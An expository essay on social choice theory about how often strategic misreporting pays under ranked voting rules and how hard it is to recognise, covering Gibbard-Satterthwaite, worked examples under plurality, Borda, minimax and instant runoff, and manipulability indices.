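# Does the manipulability of voting rules matter in practice? How often misreporting pays and how hard it is to recognise

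## What counts as manipulating a vote, and can any rule prevent it?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its central object is the voting rule, a fixed procedure that takes in the voters' ballots and returns a winner. Under a ranked voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. The count uses only the submitted rankings, and a voter can sometimes get an outcome she prefers by submitting a ranking that differs from her true one.

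Misreporting preferences strategically is called strategic voting, tactical voting or manipulation. In voting theory, "manipulation" is a neutral term. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh use it for any strategic misreport and grant that a reader may not find such votes manipulative in the everyday sense. For example, a supporter of a small party who votes for the less bad of two large ones is manipulating in the technical sense, though few people would hold it against her.

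In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more candidates, every ranked voting rule anyone would seriously propose gives some voter in some election a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Sincere ballots and profitable ones

A profile is the full list of all voters' rankings of the candidates. A sincere ballot reports the voter's true ranking. An insincere ballot is a profitable manipulation if, with every other ballot fixed, it produces a result the voter truly prefers to the result of her sincere ballot. A rule is manipulable if at least one voter has a profitable manipulation in at least one profile, even if she could not have found it.

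One vote almost never changes the result of an election with thousands of voters, so a lot of the research is about groups. In a coalitional manipulation, several voters change their ballots together, and all of them prefer the new winner to the candidate who would have won if everyone had voted sincerely. When no group of any size can do this, game theorists call sincere voting a core equilibrium. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compares voting rules by how often sincere voting is a core equilibrium.

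One simple and common strategy is compromising, which means ranking an acceptable candidate above one's favourite to stop a worse one. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, illustrates it with a stylised version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which 49% of voters put Bush first, 40% put Gore first, and 11% rank Nader, then Gore, then Bush. Bush wins if only first places count, but if the Nader supporters put Gore first instead, Gore wins with 51%.

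Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one's true preference to help a candidate one likes more. A voter who likes A best and thinks B is the only serious threat might rank B last, below candidates she likes much less.

### The rules

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. Everything below first place on the ballot is irrelevant.

Two-round runoff sends the two candidates with the most first places to a second round, where the one more voters prefer wins. Instant runoff (also called IRV, Hare, the alternative vote or single-winner ranked-choice voting) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, until one candidate is left. With three candidates, eliminating the last one leaves the top two, so the two rules can elect different winners only when there are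 four or more candidates.

The Borda rule gives each candidate points for their position on each ballot. With three candidates, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The scale is longer when there are more candidates. The candidate with the highest total wins.

A different family of rules starts from head-to-head comparisons. The margin of A over B is the number of voters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. A Condorcet winner is a candidate with a positive margin over every other candidate, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects that candidate whenever there is one. Plurality, Borda and instant runoff each fail to elect the Condorcet winner in some profiles.

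There isn't always a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet-consistent rules differ in how they deal with such cycles. Minimax finds the largest margin that any rival has over each candidate, and elects the candidate for whom this number is smallest. (For a Condorcet winner the number is negative, so she always wins.)

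*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) studies minimax alongside several related rules. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score. Split Cycle deletes the narrowest defeat in each cycle and elects whoever remains undefeated. Stable Voting refines Split Cycle by narrowing the field further when several candidates survive.

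### One election, counted four ways

Nine voters choose among three candidates. Ties go to the candidate who comes earlier in the alphabet.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 1 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A and B have four first places each and C has one, so A wins on the tie-break. That is the worst result for the lone C voter. If she compromises by putting B first, B wins with five first places, which she prefers to A winning.

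Under Borda the sincere totals are 4×2 + 4×1 + 0 = 12 for A, 4×1 + 4×2 + 1 = 13 for B, and 2 for C, so B wins by a point. One of the four A voters can change the result alone if she buries B by submitting A, C, B. B then loses a point and C gains one, which leaves A and B tied on 12, and A wins the alphabetical tie-break.

Minimax also elects B, who is the Condorcet winner because five of the nine voters prefer B to A and eight prefer B to C. The A voters already rank A above B, so they can only weaken B by strengthening C against it. Each A voter who switches to A, C, B moves one vote from B's side to C's. After three switches, B still leads C by five to four and remains the Condorcet winner. After the fourth, C leads B by five to four. A and B then each have a worst defeat of one vote (A's against B, B's against C), while C loses to A by seven. A and B tie, and A wins the alphabetical tie-break.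 The A voters can therefore elect A, but only if all four bury B.

Under instant runoff C drops out first, the C voter's ballot passes to B, and B beats A by five to four. Nobody can get a better result by voting differently. The B voters already have their favourite. The C voter would prefer C, but she already ranks C first and no one else shares that preference. The A voters would lose a last round against B by five to four whatever they did, so they would have to get B eliminated earlier. B has four first places that they cannot change, so leaving B in last place would take at least four first places each for A and C. That is at least eight ballots, and the A voters and the C voter have only five between them. Burying B doesn't help either, because the count reaches the lower part of an A voter's ballot only once A is out.

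How easily each rule can be manipulated depends on the voters' preferences, so this example does not support a ranking of the rules. Suppose two of the B voters rank C, B, A instead, leaving four A voters, two B voters and three C voters. Under instant runoff, B now has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, both remaining B ballots pass to A, and A beats C by six to three. But if a single C voter submits B, C, A, then A has four first places, B three and C two. C is eliminated and B beats A by five to four, which the voter who switched prefers. Minimax also becomes easier to manipulate. B still wins when everyone is sincere, but two A voters are now enough to elect A by burying B.

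Conitzer and Walsh give reasons to be wary of compromise under plurality, even when it elects the candidate who beats each of the others head to head, as it did in the original election. Voters abandon a candidate because they expect her to lose, and they may expect it only because nobody knows how well liked she is. The count then hides her real support, so voters begin the next election with the same mistaken expectation. Voters who know less about the race also cast less effective ballots, and those who know more spend effort on tactics that they could have spent on something useful.

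Burying can backfire even more badly. Under Borda, suppose the four B voters anticipate the A voters' plan and do the same, so that all eight rank their rival last. The totals become 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so C wins even though eight of the nine voters think C is the worst candidate. C also wins under minimax, beating each of the others by five votes to four. This doesn't conflict with the definition of a profitable manipulation, which holds the other ballots fixed, but in a real election other voters may change their ballots too.

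### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a ranked voting rule always elects exactly one winner, without using chance, and accepts every possible ranking from every voter. Suppose also that it has at least three possible winners, meaning candidates who each win in some profile. Then either the rule is manipulable or one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners wins no matter how the others vote.

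Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this result from a more general theorem about any procedure in which each participant picks an action and the actions together determine the outcome. Only trivial procedures of this kind give every participant, whatever her preferences, an action that is best regardless of what the others do. Because the actions need not be rankings, replacing rankings with scores or ticks does not avoid the problem.

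Bonanno, in *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, shows why the theorem holds in the smallest case, with two voters and three candidates x, y and z. Each voter has six possible rankings, so a voting rule is a table of 36 cells with a winner in each. If a candidate whom both voters put first must always win, 12 cells are settled. Each of the other 24 can hold any of the three candidates, which leaves about 282 billion possible rules, and all but two of them are manipulable.

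In the cell where voter 1 reports x, y, z and voter 2 reports y, z, x, the winner cannot be z, because voter 1 could then put y first, agree with voter 2 and get y, which she prefers. So the winner is x or y. Suppose it is x. This is voter 2's last choice, so she would switch to any report that changed the winner. If nobody can manipulate, then, x must win against every ballot voter 2 could cast. It must also win if voter 1 ranks x, z, y, since otherwise she would report x, y, z and get her favourite. Voter 1 can thus always secure x by putting it first.

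Voter 1's power over x extends to the other candidates. Suppose voter 1 ranks y, x, z and voter 2 ranks z, y, x. If z won, voter 1 could get x by putting x first. If x won, voter 2 could get y by putting y first, as voter 1 does. So y must win, although voter 2 would rather have z. Similar steps fill the remaining cells, and voter 1's first choice wins in all of them. If the starting cell had held y, voter 2 would have been the dictator. These two dictatorships are the two exceptions among the 282 billion rules.

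Dropping a condition makes it possible to prevent manipulation. With only two candidates, for example, voters cannot manipulate majority rule, because voting against their own preference can only help the candidate they like less.

Restricting the possible rankings also prevents manipulation, in theory. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed along a line, such as from left to right, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they lie from her favourite on either side. For this case, Conitzer and Walsh describe the median rule, which orders an odd number of voters by their favourites' positions on the line and elects the middle voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by reporting a favourite to the winner's right, which moves the result further from her true favourite. The nine voters above have single-peaked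 preferences on the line A, B, C. Four favour A, four favour B and one favours C, so the fifth voter's favourite, B, wins. However, nobody can make an electorate's preferences single-peaked. An election office could reject every ballot that doesn't fit the line, but voters whose true rankings don't fit would then have to misreport them to vote.

### Ties and lotteries

The theorem requires exactly one winner, but ordinary voting rules produce ties. One reply is that every election ends with somebody in office, so we can add a fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, and apply the theorem to the resulting rule. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, object that voters often cannot predict how a tie will end. Their expectations can also differ. When the House of Representatives settled the presidential election of 1824, the outcome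 surprised some voters more than others. Duggan and Schwartz therefore let a rule return a set of tied winners. They show that some voter in some profile can still gain by misreporting if there are at least three candidates, each candidate is among the winners in some profile, there is no voter whose favourite always wins alone, and ties are mildly limited when the voters nearly all agree. They define "gain" demandingly: whatever chances the voter gives to the tied candidates before and after she changes her ballot, some utilities that fit her ranking make the change worthwhile.

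Voting rules that use chance can be strategy-proof, meaning not manipulable, but the options are limited. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules under which the ballots determine each candidate's probability of winning, and measured a voter's gain by expected utility. One strategy-proof rule draws a ballot at random and elects its top candidate. Another draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard called these examples unattractive and proved that no strategy-proof rule of this type is much better. Every such rule is a probability mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or limit the winner to a fixed pair of candidates. If there are three or more candidates and the rule must never elect someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival, the only strategy-proof rules left pick a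 voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and elect that voter's top candidate. Holliday and colleagues also use expected utility to handle ties. They give tied candidates equal chances of winning and count a manipulation as profitable if it raises the voter's expected utility.

### What the theorem leaves open

Manipulability is a weak property, because a rule has it if even one voter can gain by misreporting in even one situation. Bonanno describes a plurality election with three voters in which voter 1's vote counts for 1.5 points and the other two votes count for 1 point each. Voter 1 can never gain by misreporting. If the other two agree, their candidate wins with at least 2 points whatever she does, and if they disagree, whoever she puts first wins. But the other two voters can each gain in some situations, so the rule counts as manipulable.

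In the nine-voter election, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6^9 = 10,077,696 profiles. The theorem guarantees that under each of plurality, Borda, minimax and instant runoff, at least one of these profiles is manipulable, but it doesn't establish whether the number is closer to one or to ten million. Holliday and colleagues point out that it also leaves largely open how hard it is for a voter to recognise her chance, so a manipulable rule might still resist manipulation in practice. Later theorems, including one by Friedgut, Keller and colleagues, give lower bounds on how common manipulable profiles are.

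The frequency of manipulation is the total probability of all the profiles in which someone can gain by misreporting, so it depends on how likely each profile is. Two probability models recur throughout the research. Under one of them, impartial culture, every voter independently draws one of the possible rankings with equal chance. For nine voters and three candidates, this makes all 10,077,696 profiles equally likely. The election in the table above, whose three rankings can be distributed among the voters in 630 ways, comes up about once in 16,000 draws. The model is easy to compute with but doesn't resemble politics much, because no candidate is more popular than another except by luck, and one voter's ranking doesn't help predict another's.

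In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points in a space whose dimensions stand for political issues, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. In the version that Holliday and colleagues use, the points are drawn at random on a plane, with a normal distribution in each direction, and a candidate's utility for a voter is minus the square of the distance between them. Neighbouring voters have similar rankings, and a candidate near the centre has an advantage. Chamberlin and Cohen's *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory* was already using spatial assumptions to get beyond impartial culture in 1978. The choice has empirical support, since the spatial model in Tideman and Plassmann's *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the "best" candidate?* (2014) can generate data with the same statistical structure as data from actual elections. Because a rule's record may depend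 on the model, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman's *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015) tests 54 rules on impartial culture, two spatial models and elections generated from survey data.

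## Why might a manipulable rule still resist manipulation?

To manipulate an election, a voter needs an opportunity and has to recognise it. Holliday and colleagues build an argument on this distinction in four steps:

1. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, every reasonable ranked voting rule is manipulable.
2. The existence of a manipulable profile is little evidence about how often voters have an opportunity.
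3. It is also little evidence about how hard the opportunity is to recognise, whether the voter knows every other ballot or only something about them.
4. A manipulable rule may therefore be relatively resistant to manipulation, because opportunities are rare, because they are hard to recognise, or through a mixture of both.

A rule that can be manipulated in theory may or may not resist manipulation in practice. Finding out requires measuring, for each rule, how often misreporting would benefit a voter and how hard those opportunities are to recognise.

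A voter may lack the information she needs to manipulate, or may struggle to find the right ballot. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) lists three things she must know: her own preferences, everyone else's, and how the rule works, though it later says that a general idea of the electorate may be enough. She then has to find the right ballot. With three candidates she can try all six rankings, but with ten there are 3,628,800. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) adds that preferences may shift before election day, that she may not know who will turn out, and that other voters may have chosen what to reveal to her.

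Researchers define "resistance" differently. Green-Armytage and colleagues define it as the likelihood that no group of voters can change the sincere result to their mutual advantage. This measures only how often manipulation is possible, so a rule scores badly if opportunities are common, even if they are very hard to recognise. Holliday and colleagues ask whether neural networks can learn to manipulate a rule from limited information, which also takes into account how hard manipulation is.

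### From Borda to Merrill

The oldest defence of a manipulable rule relied on voters being honest, rather than on opportunities to manipulate being rare or hard to recognise. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his points system to the French Academy of Science in 1770, and Condorcet and others objected that voters could misreport their preferences. Borda replied, in a quotation Dowding and van Hees take from a 1958 book by Duncan Black, "My scheme is only intended for honest men".

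Gibbard thought a voting rule could be manipulable without voters manipulating it all the time. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of seminar slides on the 1973 paper, summarises his view that people are not always in a position to manipulate, and that those who are may fail to do so out of ignorance, integrity or stupidity. Vlek also quotes a remark from a 2002 handbook that such ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

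Voters' integrity, which was Borda's defence, offers a manipulable rule some protection. Berker and colleagues mention Australian parties whose own voters punished them for issuing tactical how-to-vote cards in instant runoff elections. Ignorance and stupidity can also prevent manipulation, and they correspond roughly to what later authors call difficulty.

Ludwin (1978), in *Strategic voting and the borda method*, argued that the correct strategy under Borda's rule becomes less clear as the number of voters and candidates grows. He expected strategic voting mostly in committees, where the voters are few and the outcome affects them directly. But he also saw that campaign managers can use opinion polls on voters' preferences to work out the best strategy and tell their supporters how to vote, even if individual voters could not work it out themselves.

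The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem classes all ordinary voting rules as manipulable, so they can be compared on manipulability only by degree. Researchers began to estimate how often each rule could be manipulated. In 1985, Chamberlin measured how well rules resist manipulation by coalitions. According to Green-Armytage and colleagues, he used both impartial culture and a spatial model. Holliday and colleagues credit Merrill (1988) with treating resistance to manipulation as an important criterion for comparing voting rules.

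### Two imaginary rules

A rule can give voters more opportunities to benefit from misreporting but make those opportunities harder to recognise. The numbers in the table below are all invented. They describe a voter who takes part in many elections under each of two rules, X and Y, and misreports whenever she recognises that it would benefit her.

| Invented figures | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|
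| Elections in which she has an opportunity | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those opportunities she recognises | 10% | 80% |
| Elections she manipulates | 2% | 4% |
| Gain from each manipulation (points of utility) | 10 | 3 |
| Average gain per election | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Elections in which she makes a mistaken attempt | 4% | 1% |
| Average loss from each mistaken attempt | 4 | 4 |
| Average loss per election | 0.16 | 0.04 |
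| Net gain per election | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Suppose a voter could gain by misreporting in 20% of elections under rule X but recognises only 10% of these opportunities, while under rule Y she could gain in 5% of elections and recognises 80% of the opportunities. If she misreports whenever she recognises an opportunity, she manipulates X in 2% of elections and Y in 4%, although X is manipulable four times as often. Comparing the rules only by how often opportunities arise would therefore favour Y, while comparing them only by how often voters recognise those opportunities would favour X, which in this case is also the rule she manipulates less. If she recognised 30% of the opportunities under X, she would manipulate it in 6% of elections, more often than Y, even though opportunities under X would still be much harder to spot.

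Each successful insincere ballot is worth more under X than under Y, so she gains more under X before her mistakes are counted. Once they are counted, she gains more under Y, because two out of three of her insincere ballots under X are errors, against one in five under Y. A voter who knew this about herself might well decide to vote sincerely under X.

In real elections, a voter may be more likely to notice an opportunity to manipulate when a lot is at stake, in which case an average recognition rate understates what manipulation is worth to her. She may also recognise an opportunity and then choose the wrong ballot.

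### One voter or a whole camp

Holliday and colleagues study a single manipulator, and Green-Armytage and colleagues study groups. The choice affects difficulty as well as frequency.

On a small panel, information can be easy to get. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, suggest that a panel member could ask colleagues during a coffee break how they will rank the interview candidates. A group in a large electorate has more power than a single voter, but its members must agree on a plan and carry it out. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that some members may be tempted to elect a different candidate, whom the rest of the group dislikes, and that voters outside the group may be able to block the plan. Their measure of how often coalitional manipulation is possible deliberately ignores these difficulties, so it can be high even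 if few groups ever manage to manipulate a vote. Ludwin's campaign managers are one way for a group to overcome these obstacles.

### Before the vote and after the count

A manipulation counts as profitable if a voter who knew the other ballots would have gained from it. A voter who sees all the ballots after the count may regret having voted sincerely, or having manipulated, even if her choice was sensible given what she knew at the time.

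*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen 2007) gives an example of such a bet. A voter values her three candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. She thinks her favourite has a 0.7 probability of outscoring her second choice and a 0.8 probability of outscoring her last choice, and that her second choice has a 0.7 probability of outscoring her last. Lehtinen's decision rule weights the gain from burying her second choice, which means ranking that candidate last, by how close she expects the race between her top two to be. The weighted gain is 0.24 and the expected loss is about 0.04, so she buries her second choice. If she has misjudged the race, her ballot may elect the candidate she likes least.

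Burying can be even more attractive in the nine-voter election from the previous section. Suppose one of the A voters, whose ranking is A, B, C, knows only the first places: four for A, four for B and one for C. Each of the other eight voters could have either of two rankings, which makes 256 possible elections. If the others are sincere and the rule is Borda, burying B makes A win instead of B in 56 of them. In 2 it makes C win instead of a candidate she prefers, and in the remaining 198 it changes nothing. She can't tell whether burying B would help, and it probably wouldn't. But if she considers the 256 elections equally likely, it is still a good bet unless her dislike of C is extreme. A voter can therefore easily see that an insincere ballot is worth trying even when she can't tell whether it will help. A measure of difficulty based only on whether voters can identify the manipulable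 profiles would overstate Borda's resistance to manipulation.

### Difficulty favours the skilled

In his 1973 dissertation, Satterthwaite objected to manipulable rules on the grounds that each person is supposed to have one equal vote, but voters who understand election strategy have an advantage over those who don't. Dowding and van Hees discuss this objection, which is similar to Conitzer and Walsh's worry about less informed voters, described in the previous section. The objection is especially strong against a rule protected mainly by the difficulty of manipulating it.

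If opportunities to manipulate rule X fall on all voters equally often, a recognition rate of 10% could mean that every voter notices one opportunity in ten, or that a tenth of voters notice every opportunity and the rest notice none. In the second case, the experts manipulate in 20% of elections and everyone else never does. Under rule Y, even a perfect expert could manipulate in only 5% of elections. Rare opportunities limit skilled and unskilled voters alike, so resistance that comes from rarity seems worth more than the same amount of resistance that comes from difficulty, at least to anyone who cares about equality between voters.

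Dowding and van Hees reply that the problem is unequal information, not the possibility of manipulation. They argue that to vote strategically, people have to understand the voting rule, think about their whole ranking and learn what their fellow citizens want, all of which a democracy should welcome. This is fairly convincing for a voter who follows the polls and works out that her favourite can't win, but less so where the obstacle is computation, because she would learn very little about her fellow citizens by searching through millions of rankings.

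Help from others doesn't remove the inequality either, because if campaigns do the calculating, the advantage passes from clever individuals to well-organised parties. Holliday and colleagues note that people may use a neural network to help them manipulate with limited information. Protection that rests on human limitations is weaker against a voter with such a tool.

Dowding and van Hees also consider an inequality unrelated to skill. In the 2000 US presidential election, Nader's supporters could usefully switch to Gore, almost as though they had two candidates, while supporters of Gore and Bush had no comparable option. Dowding and van Hees see no unfairness in this, since each voter still cast one vote and could use it as they liked.

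### Assumed preferences and mistaken ballots

Every estimate of how often manipulation pays depends on assumed preferences, so the 20% for rule X might be 5% for another electorate. Green-Armytage and colleagues found their results highly robust across their six sources of simulated elections, which is good evidence about the order of the rules but weaker evidence about how often any real electorate would face an opportunity to manipulate. Berker and colleagues avoid assuming a distribution of preferences by asking how many extra copies of her sincere ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to do at least as well as with her best manipulation. Their measure can't replace an estimate of frequency, because the worst case may be a profile that almost never occurs. It also favours different rules. Borda does best on this measure in large electorates, whereas Holliday and colleagues found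 Borda highly manipulable by networks with limited information.

Voters may also misreport without gaining from it. Someone who misreads a poll or misunderstands the rule may abandon her favourite for no benefit, and a count of successful manipulations leaves her out. This weakens the argument that difficulty protects a rule. Ballots remain informative if voters respond to the difficulty by voting sincerely, but if they only become worse at manipulating, their ballots are still insincere and they gain less from them. In the table, rule Y is successfully manipulated twice as often as rule X, but 5% of its ballots are insincere, against 6% for X. An official who wants to know what the public thinks should therefore prefer Y.

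### Does manipulation do any harm?

Resistance to manipulation is worth having only if manipulation is bad. Dowding and van Hees think that supporters of democracy shouldn't worry about it, and they first reject the charge that it is dishonest. A shopper who buys beer because champagne is too expensive hasn't lied about her tastes. Similarly, a Nader supporter who votes for Gore because Nader can't win really does want Gore to win, given the options. They call this sincere manipulation.

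Manipulation is insincere when a voter supports one candidate in order to elect another. In one example, x is the status quo and wins unless another option has more first places than any of its rivals. Four voters rank the options, from best to worst, as yzx, xyz, zxy and zyx, so z wins with two first places. If the second voter, who likes z least, puts y first instead, y and z tie with two first places each, and x, her real favourite, wins by default.

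They then prove which rules are immune to insincere manipulation, meaning that any group able to manipulate can do so sincerely, by moving the candidate it wants to the top and leaving the rest of the ranking alone. A rule is immune exactly when a winner still wins after some voters change their ballots to put that winner first, even if they also reorder the other candidates. Plurality meets this condition because it ignores everything below first place, but Borda does not. In the nine-voter election, the A voter who buries B already ranks A first, so she has no sincere way to get the result she wants.

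Satterthwaite's remaining objections were that strategic voting wastes effort, encourages voters to hide their preferences, obscures what representatives really think and makes results unpredictable. Dowding and van Hees answer that finding out what others want is part of politics, not a waste of effort. They argue that deception doesn't depend on manipulability, because even in a two-candidate race Bush supporters could pose as Gore supporters so that complacent Gore voters stay at home. They also argue that constituents need to know how their representatives vote more than what those representatives privately prefer. They consider unpredictability perhaps the strongest objection, but think it also gives people more reason to inform themselves. They concede that manipulation may do great harm in some cases, depending partly on how likely people are to manipulate and in what way, so even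 on their view someone needs to find out how often it occurs.

Lehtinen goes further and argues that strategic voting can improve results. In his simulated Borda elections, with 201 voters, three candidates and noisy information about the other voters' rankings, the candidate with the highest total utility wins more often when voters maximise their expected utility than when they are all sincere. A sincere ranking doesn't record how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to the next, but the decision to misreport partly depends on it. A voter has little reason to bury her second choice if she likes that candidate almost as much as her favourite, and more reason the wider the gap. Broadly liked candidates therefore lose fewer points to burying than others do, an effect Lehtinen calls counterbalancing. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary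 Agendas*, also found higher average utility under strategic voting in simulated parliamentary votes.

Ianovski and colleagues found that manipulation usually lowered welfare in simulated elections, most of them with panels of ten. In each election, one voter knew all the other ballots and manipulated optimally while everyone else voted sincerely. They tested 15 rules that give points for each position on the ballot. Manipulation did the most damage under rules that penalise low rankings heavily. It consistently raised welfare under only a few rules, including plurality, though plurality still produced the lowest welfare overall.

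Part of this disagreement comes from how welfare is defined. Ianovski and colleagues compute it from the candidates' positions in the voters' true rankings, which leaves out the strength of preference behind Lehtinen's result. One of their measures is the winner's true Borda score. Sincere voting under Borda maximises this score by definition, so manipulating Borda can only lower it or leave it unchanged. They also report that strategic voting does harm in Lehtinen's own work when the measure is how often the Condorcet winner is elected.

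The effect of manipulation also depends on how many voters attempt it, and which ones. Ianovski and colleagues describe a model by Chen and Yang of open primaries, where members of one party may vote on the other party's nominee. The outcome is worst when only the intruders are strategic and pick the most extreme candidate they can, and best when everyone is strategic, because the party's own voters then rally behind a moderate. Lehtinen says that under many rules the benefits of strategic voting may shrink or turn into losses if only some types of voter do it, though he finds Borda fairly robust. A rule difficult enough that only a minority manipulate it could therefore produce worse outcomes than one that everybody finds easy to manipulate.

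A successful manipulation may do little damage. Lu and colleagues (also summarised by Ianovski and colleagues) used voting data from Dublin West to simulate Borda elections that a group with partial information tried to manipulate. The group's chance of influencing the result could be very high, but the other voters never lost more than 5% of their welfare. The group was most likely to succeed when many of the other voters already liked its candidate.

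All these figures concern single elections, but Green-Armytage and colleagues worry mainly about voters making a habit of compromising. They accept that one successful compromise under plurality may raise or lower total utility. But when voters compromise repeatedly, a third party can hardly challenge the two established ones, even with a better candidate, and politicians who expect little competition have less reason to perform well. Like Conitzer and Walsh, they also worry that the ballots don't show what voters really want, and they add that this weakens the legitimacy of the results. Distinguishing sincere from insincere manipulation doesn't resolve the worry about entrenchment, because the compromises that entrench the two parties are sincere.

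Green-Armytage and colleagues expect successful burying to reduce total utility, but they say its long-run effects are poorly understood. The single-winner rules in common use, such as plurality, runoffs and instant runoff, give voters no incentive to bury.

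## How often could a single voter gain by misreporting?

The usual way to measure how often a voter could gain by misreporting is to count profiles. The Nitzan-Kelly index of a voting rule is the share of all profiles in which at least one voter could gain this way. Counting every profile equally amounts to assuming impartial culture. Veselova (2012) traces the index to papers by Shmuel Nitzan in 1985 and Jerry Kelly in 1988.

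### Three voters, by hand

Under plurality with three voters, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking, if two voters share a favourite, that candidate wins. The third voter can't change the result, and the other two already have the winner they want. Manipulation is therefore possible only when the voters have three different favourites. The second voter's favourite differs from the first's with probability 2/3, and the third's then differs from both with probability 1/3, so this happens with probability 2/9.

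Each candidate then has one vote, and A wins the tie-break. The voter who put B first can elect C by switching to C. She gains if her true ranking is B, C, A rather than B, A, C, which has probability 1/2. Similarly, the voter who put C first can elect B, and gains if her true ranking is C, B, A. The probability that neither can gain is 1/4, so at least one can gain with probability 3/4. The index is 2/9 × 3/4 = 1/6, or 36 of the 216 profiles.

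The index counts a profile once however many voters could gain in it. In 24 of the 36 profiles only one voter could gain, and in the other 12 two could. If both misreport, they exchange votes and A still wins. In *Computing the Degree of Manipulability in the Case of Multiple Choice*, Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues describe a finer index that separates profiles by the number of voters who can manipulate. The chance that a particular voter could gain is smaller than the index. Here it is 2/27, or about 7%, compared with a 17% chance that at least one voter could.

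Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, explains why he chose to count profiles. He had considered grading rules by how far a voter must depart from her true ranking, since her colleagues might notice a large lie. But every manipulable rule can be manipulated at some profile by the smallest possible change, so this measure would rate them all the same. He also considered how much information a manipulator needs, which nobody had yet defined precisely.

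### Small electorates

Computers can check every profile when there are only a few voters. Aleskerov and Kurbanov did this in 1999 for a range of rules with alphabetical tie-breaking. *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules* (Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, 2011) reprints most of their results and adds new ones in which all tied candidates count as winners. Whether a voter gains then depends on how she compares sets of candidates. A cautious voter looks first at the worst candidate in each set, while a hopeful voter looks first at the best.

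The table gives the percentage of three-candidate profiles that are manipulable. Antiplurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places, and Coombs repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places.

| Rule | 3 voters, alphabetical ties | 4 voters, alphabetical ties | 3 cautious voters, ties stand | 3 hopeful voters, ties stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiplurality | 26.4 | 27.5 | 11.1 | 61.1 |
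| Borda | 23.6 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 41.7 |
| Coombs | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 50.0 |
| Plurality | 16.7 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Black | 11.1 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Nanson | 11.1 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Instant runoff | 11.1 | 9.3 | 22.2 | 0 |

When ties are broken alphabetically, Borda and antiplurality score high on the manipulability index, and instant runoff, Black and Nanson score low. But in electorates this small, the results depend heavily on how ties are treated. Under plurality, a voter facing a three-way tie can always turn it into a certain win for her second choice. Cautious voters all prefer that win to the tie, so every profile with three different favourites is manipulable and the index is 2/9. Hopeful voters prefer the tie, so the index falls to zero.

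Borda had a reputation for being especially easy to manipulate, and Kelly cites Nitzan's 1985 study, among others, as a source. He tested this reputation by comparing Borda with a random sample of all possible rules. With two voters and three candidates, there are 36 possible profiles (pairs of rankings), and Borda with ties broken alphabetically is manipulable in 14 of them. Kelly generated 50,000 rules by choosing a winner at random for each profile, then discarded dictatorships and rules with fewer than three possible winners. The remaining rules were manipulable in about 31 profiles on average, and only one did as well as Borda.

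This is weak praise, because a random table is a terrible voting rule. Kelly therefore drew another 50,000 rules that never elect a candidate whom both voters rank below the same rival. On average, these were manipulable in 16.5 profiles. Kelly also drew 1,000 responsive rules, under which a winner who moves up on some ballots still wins if nothing else changes. These averaged 13.4, slightly better than Borda. So with two voters, Borda is about average among rules that anyone might want to use. It is manipulable more often when there are more candidates, reaching 348 of 576 profiles, or 60%, with four.

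Kelly also showed that the lowest possible count for two voters and three candidates is 2 of 36 profiles. One rule that achieves it elects voter 1's favourite unless voter 2 ranks candidate x last, in which case voter 1 chooses between y and z. Voter 1 never gains by misreporting. Voter 2 gains in only two profiles, where she likes x second best and can get her favourite by ranking x last. The rule is nearly a dictatorship, so nobody would adopt it just for its low index. Kelly found rules at every count from 2 to 36, so a designer can in principle accept slightly more manipulability in exchange for a better rule.

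*Manipulability measures of common social choice functions* (Smith, 1999) used random sampling and four measures to compare how manipulable Borda, plurality, minimax and a rule based on the uncovered set are. (A candidate is uncovered if no rival both beats her and beats everyone she beats.) Minimax and the uncovered-set rule were relatively immune to manipulation, whether the manipulator knew all the other voters' preferences or none of them. Borda was especially manipulable by a voter who knew all the others' preferences.

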